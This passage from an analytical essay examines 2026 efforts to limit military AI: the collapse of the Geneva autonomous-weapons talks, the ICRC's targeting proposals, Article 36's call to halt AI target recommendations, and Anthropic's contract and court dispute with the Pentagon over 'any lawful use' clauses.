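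The talks ran through the last night and ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a report in The Guardian, says the conference asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, calls the result a minimal agreement.

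The accounts differ on who was responsible. The Guardian's report emphasises Russia's objections, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also names the United States.

The words "by consensus" may matter as much as the missing promise of a treaty, because any state that opposes a limit on targets can keep it out of the new text, just as it could in November. States that want stronger rules could negotiate elsewhere, as others did when they banned anti-personnel mines. They might get a better text, but it would not bind countries that stayed out.

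### The Red Cross proposal and its opponents

The ICRC accepted the July draft as a basis for negotiations but asked for two additions. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents a person in some other way. The other would limit the remaining autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. Together with the ban on weapons whose effects are unpredictable, these would be the most specific rules on targets in any of the proposals.

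Without the reference to target profiles, the makers of a drone that searches for a particular phone signal instead of a human shape could say that it was looking for a phone. Under the ICRC's wording, the drone would still be illegal if the signal represented the phone's owner. But the same wording would allow a weapon to attack a tank with four people inside, because the profile describes the tank.

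Besides the risk to surrendering and wounded soldiers, the ICRC cites two dangers beyond the battlefield as reasons for the ban on targeting people. Police forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law lets them use force only as a last resort, and armed groups and criminals might acquire them. Both dangers are easier to prevent before factories mass-produce the weapons.

Some states object that AI can make attacks more careful. President Trump's memorandum states that it can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". A limit on targets could therefore do harm in some cases. Suppose enemy soldiers are using a civilian bus, the enemy is jamming radio links, and the only options are an autonomous drone and an artillery barrage. The ICRC's rule would forbid the drone, but the barrage would be subject only to the ordinary law. The ICRC can answer that the bus may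 go back to carrying civilians before the drone arrives, and that a rule has to suit most cases. Neither side has published good figures on how often armies face that choice.

The memorandum also says that competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight. If they ignored a treaty too, it would restrict only the countries that complied. This is a serious problem because a target profile is software, and an army could add human shapes to it overnight without changing the drone's appearance.

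But a rule about targets is sometimes easier to check than a rule about human judgement. After the attack in Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian experts said a recovered computer contained code listing what the drones were meant to recognise. If such a list included people, it would be evidence that the weapon broke the ICRC's rule. Drone wreckage does not show whether a commander exercised an appropriate level of judgement.

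During the conference, the ICRC warned in its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026) that states had to act at once to preserve human control. The mandate that states adopted three days later committed them to neither of its additions.

### A call to halt target recommendations

None of these negotiations is mainly about software that recommends targets to people. Earlier in 2026, Moyes and Albane Guyot called on states in Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until there are international rules for it.

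Moyes and Guyot propose rules under which AI could not be the primary basis for a decision to kill. States would have to disclose which targeting functions they use and what harm results, and people could refuse to let their personal data enter such systems. Moyes and Guyot acknowledge that some states expect the technology to protect civilians, but reply that the pattern so far has been more attacks with very little human evaluation, and that hypothetical benefits should not outweigh harm that has already happened.

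The proposal responds well to Lavender as the Israeli officers described it. It restricts the evidence that the person approving a strike can rely on, not the type of target or that person's rank. An army could still attack a fighter in his house if it had better evidence than a rating.

It would be hard to apply, though, because an officer who receives a name from software and then reads a file for ten minutes could say that the file was the primary basis for the decision, even if nobody would have opened it without the software. A clearer rule might require evidence that would justify the attack without the rating. The right to refuse the use of personal data is even harder to imagine in a war, because fighters would be the first to refuse and an army would not let its enemies opt out of surveillance.

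A complete halt would also have a drawback. Software that searched only for people and places an army must not attack would presumably remain legal, since it recommends no targets. But a program that checked a target list and proposed removing a school might be part of the same product that had compiled the list. States would have to separate checking targets from selecting them.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

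While governments negotiated, Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, tried to set limits through its contract. A Pentagon policy of January 2026 requires suppliers to allow the military "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States.

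In February and March the government retaliated with measures that went well beyond the contract. It labelled Anthropic a risk to the national security supply chain, ordered federal agencies to stop dealing with the company, and told military contractors that they could not do even unrelated business with it. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists these measures in its account of the court case that followed.

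The June memorandum turned the Pentagon's position into a general policy. Contracts or other means must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. Agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year.

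Two courts then reached different results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, permanently blocked the measures. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). But she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. Anthropic had also brought a separate, narrower case before the federal appeals court in Washington (Fortune, *Judge*, 2026). In September that court upheld the supply chain risk label, with one judge dissenting. The company was considering its options (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

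At the end of September, one court had rejected the government's campaign against the company and another had accepted the 'supply chain risk' label. Both rulings, however, left the Pentagon free to use other suppliers. Judge Lin allowed this in her ruling, and Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, a commentary published on a conservative blog, summarises the Washington ruling as meaning that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

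Neither safeguard defines a valid target. The safeguard against fully autonomous weapons concerns whether a person takes part in the decision, so it would not apply if Claude ranked a list of buildings and an officer approved each strike, even if one of the buildings was a school. The second safeguard concerns surveillance within the United States, so it would not protect anyone in Gaza or Iran.

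### What does "any lawful use" specify?

An "any lawful use" clause contractually bars the Pentagon from unlawful uses, such as a deliberate attack on a hospital full of patients. But where lawyers disagree about what is lawful, the clause leaves the definition of a valid target to the Pentagon's own reading of the law.

Suppose 1,000 people in the valley work for the rebels: 300 fight, 200 make and store weapons in workshops far from the front, and 500 run schools, clinics and tax offices. On the Red Cross test, the army may attack the 300 fighters at any time, but the 200 workshop workers are civilians. On the wider American view of membership, the army could probably attack the workshop workers too. An AI supplier that agreed to "any lawful use" with two customers would have agreed to 300 possible targets for the one that applies the Red Cross test and 500 for the one that applies the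 American view.

The boundary can also change after both sides have signed the contract. In 2023 the Pentagon made its reading of the law stricter by changing its manual to presume that people are protected. A later edition could loosen that reading, and the supplier would have no say. Directive 3000.09 gives the supplier little extra protection because it is a departmental policy, not a law. If the deputy secretary waived the directive's senior review for a weapon, using that weapon could still be lawful.

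The phrase "lawful use" also doesn't specify how sure the user has to be that a target is legitimate. Lawyers who applied different standards of certainty could disagree about whether the army may attack the villager's truck, and each would consider their own answer consistent with "lawful use".

Enforcement is also difficult. A supplier that cannot see how the military uses its model on a classified network cannot know whether the use is lawful, and would normally learn of a breach from a journalist or an investigation after the attack. Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons has the same problem, but an inspector could at least check whether a model had been connected directly to a weapon. To check whether a strike was lawful, the inspector would have to find out what the commander knew.

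A more specific clause could let the supplier know what it had agreed to support while leaving the decision to the military. It might name the edition of the manual that applies, require evidence about each person's function in an armed group, and oblige the user to keep records of rejected recommendations.

### Elected governments and private refusals

The main argument for the Pentagon's position is democratic. Voters can remove a government, and Congress and the courts can question it, but voters do not choose an AI company's board. The June memorandum appeals to an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" from elections down to the soldiers who carry out a mission. If a company can forbid a lawful operation, it has some control over defence policy without having to answer for the result.

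A further, practical argument is that commanders need to know before an operation that their software will work. If four suppliers each had their own definition of a fully autonomous weapon, the same mission might be possible on one system and forbidden on another. A supplier that could switch off its model during a battle could get soldiers killed.

Developers can answer that refusing to sell a system does not decide who will be attacked, because the government can still buy from a competitor or build its own. A developer may also know things about its product that the customer does not. If its tests showed that a model mistook one surrendering soldier in five for an attacker, refusing to supply it for an autonomous weapon would be much like an aircraft maker refusing to certify a faulty wing. An elected government has good reason to want that information, which weakens the case for punishing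 the company that provides it.

People on a target list usually can't vote in the country attacking them, so elections give them little protection. They can't vote for a company's directors either, and a company may change its rules when a large contract is at stake.

The government's case is strongest against a supplier that keeps the power to disable a system soldiers are already using, and much weaker against one that states its terms before signing and leaves the customer free to decline. The June memorandum covers the first situation directly. Its clause on ending contracts could also apply to a company that had only refused terms, depending on how agencies interpret a "pattern of conduct".

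The effect of a company's refusal also depends on how many suppliers there are. If only one company makes a model good enough for a task, its refusal is close to a veto on government policy. If five companies do and four accept the government's terms, the fifth stays out of work it objects to but probably changes nothing for the people under attack.

Refusals that developers train into a model are harder to classify. The memorandum forbids companies to keep the capability to "prevent use of" a system, and an official might argue that a model trained to refuse to plan an attack on a hospital breaks this rule. The developer could reply that the government tested and accepted the refusal as part of the product it bought. A contract should settle this in advance, because a planner who meets an unexpected refusal during an operation will want it removed quickly.

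### Which limits would have applied?

The limits cover very different things when applied to a Harpy-type weapon, Lavender and Maven. The table shows all three as if the relevant rule bound their users, but it may not. For example, Directive 3000.09 applies only to the US military.

| Limit | Restricts the target? | Harpy-type weapon | Lavender, as the officers described it | Maven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
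| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | No, though some exemptions apply only to weapons used against materiel | Needs senior approval before development and before use | Not covered, because it is not a weapon system | Probably not covered, for the same reason |
| Experts' report of September 2026 | Mainly restricts effects and human control | Covered if its attacks can kill | Not covered while a person approves each strike | Not covered while a person approves each strike |
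| ICRC's two additions | Yes | Allowed against military radars | Not covered | Not covered |
| Article 36's call | No, restricts the evidence | Not covered | Halted | Halted as a source of recommended targets |
| Anthropic's safeguards | No | Would bar Claude from such a weapon | Would not bar Claude, since a person approves strikes and the surveillance is not in the United States | Would not bar Claude while a person approves strikes |
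| "Any lawful use" | Only as the user reads the law | Allowed if the user considers the attack lawful | Allowed if the user considers it lawful | Allowed if the user considers it lawful |

More rules apply to the Harpy-type weapon than to the other two systems, although its target profile is the closest of the three to a legal category. Far fewer apply to Lavender, even though it rated people on a status that no sensor can detect. This is because rule-makers were mostly concerned with machines that act without a person, and Lavender's ratings went to an officer before any bombing.

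Suppose the United States built its own version of Lavender for use in the valley. The 2023 directive would not require senior approval for the system, and the experts' report would not cover it as long as an officer approved each strike. A supplier that had accepted "any lawful use" could object only if the use was unlawful. Whether the tax clerk's name could lawfully stay on the list would depend largely on the Pentagon's definition of membership, and on how the people who labelled the training data had understood it.
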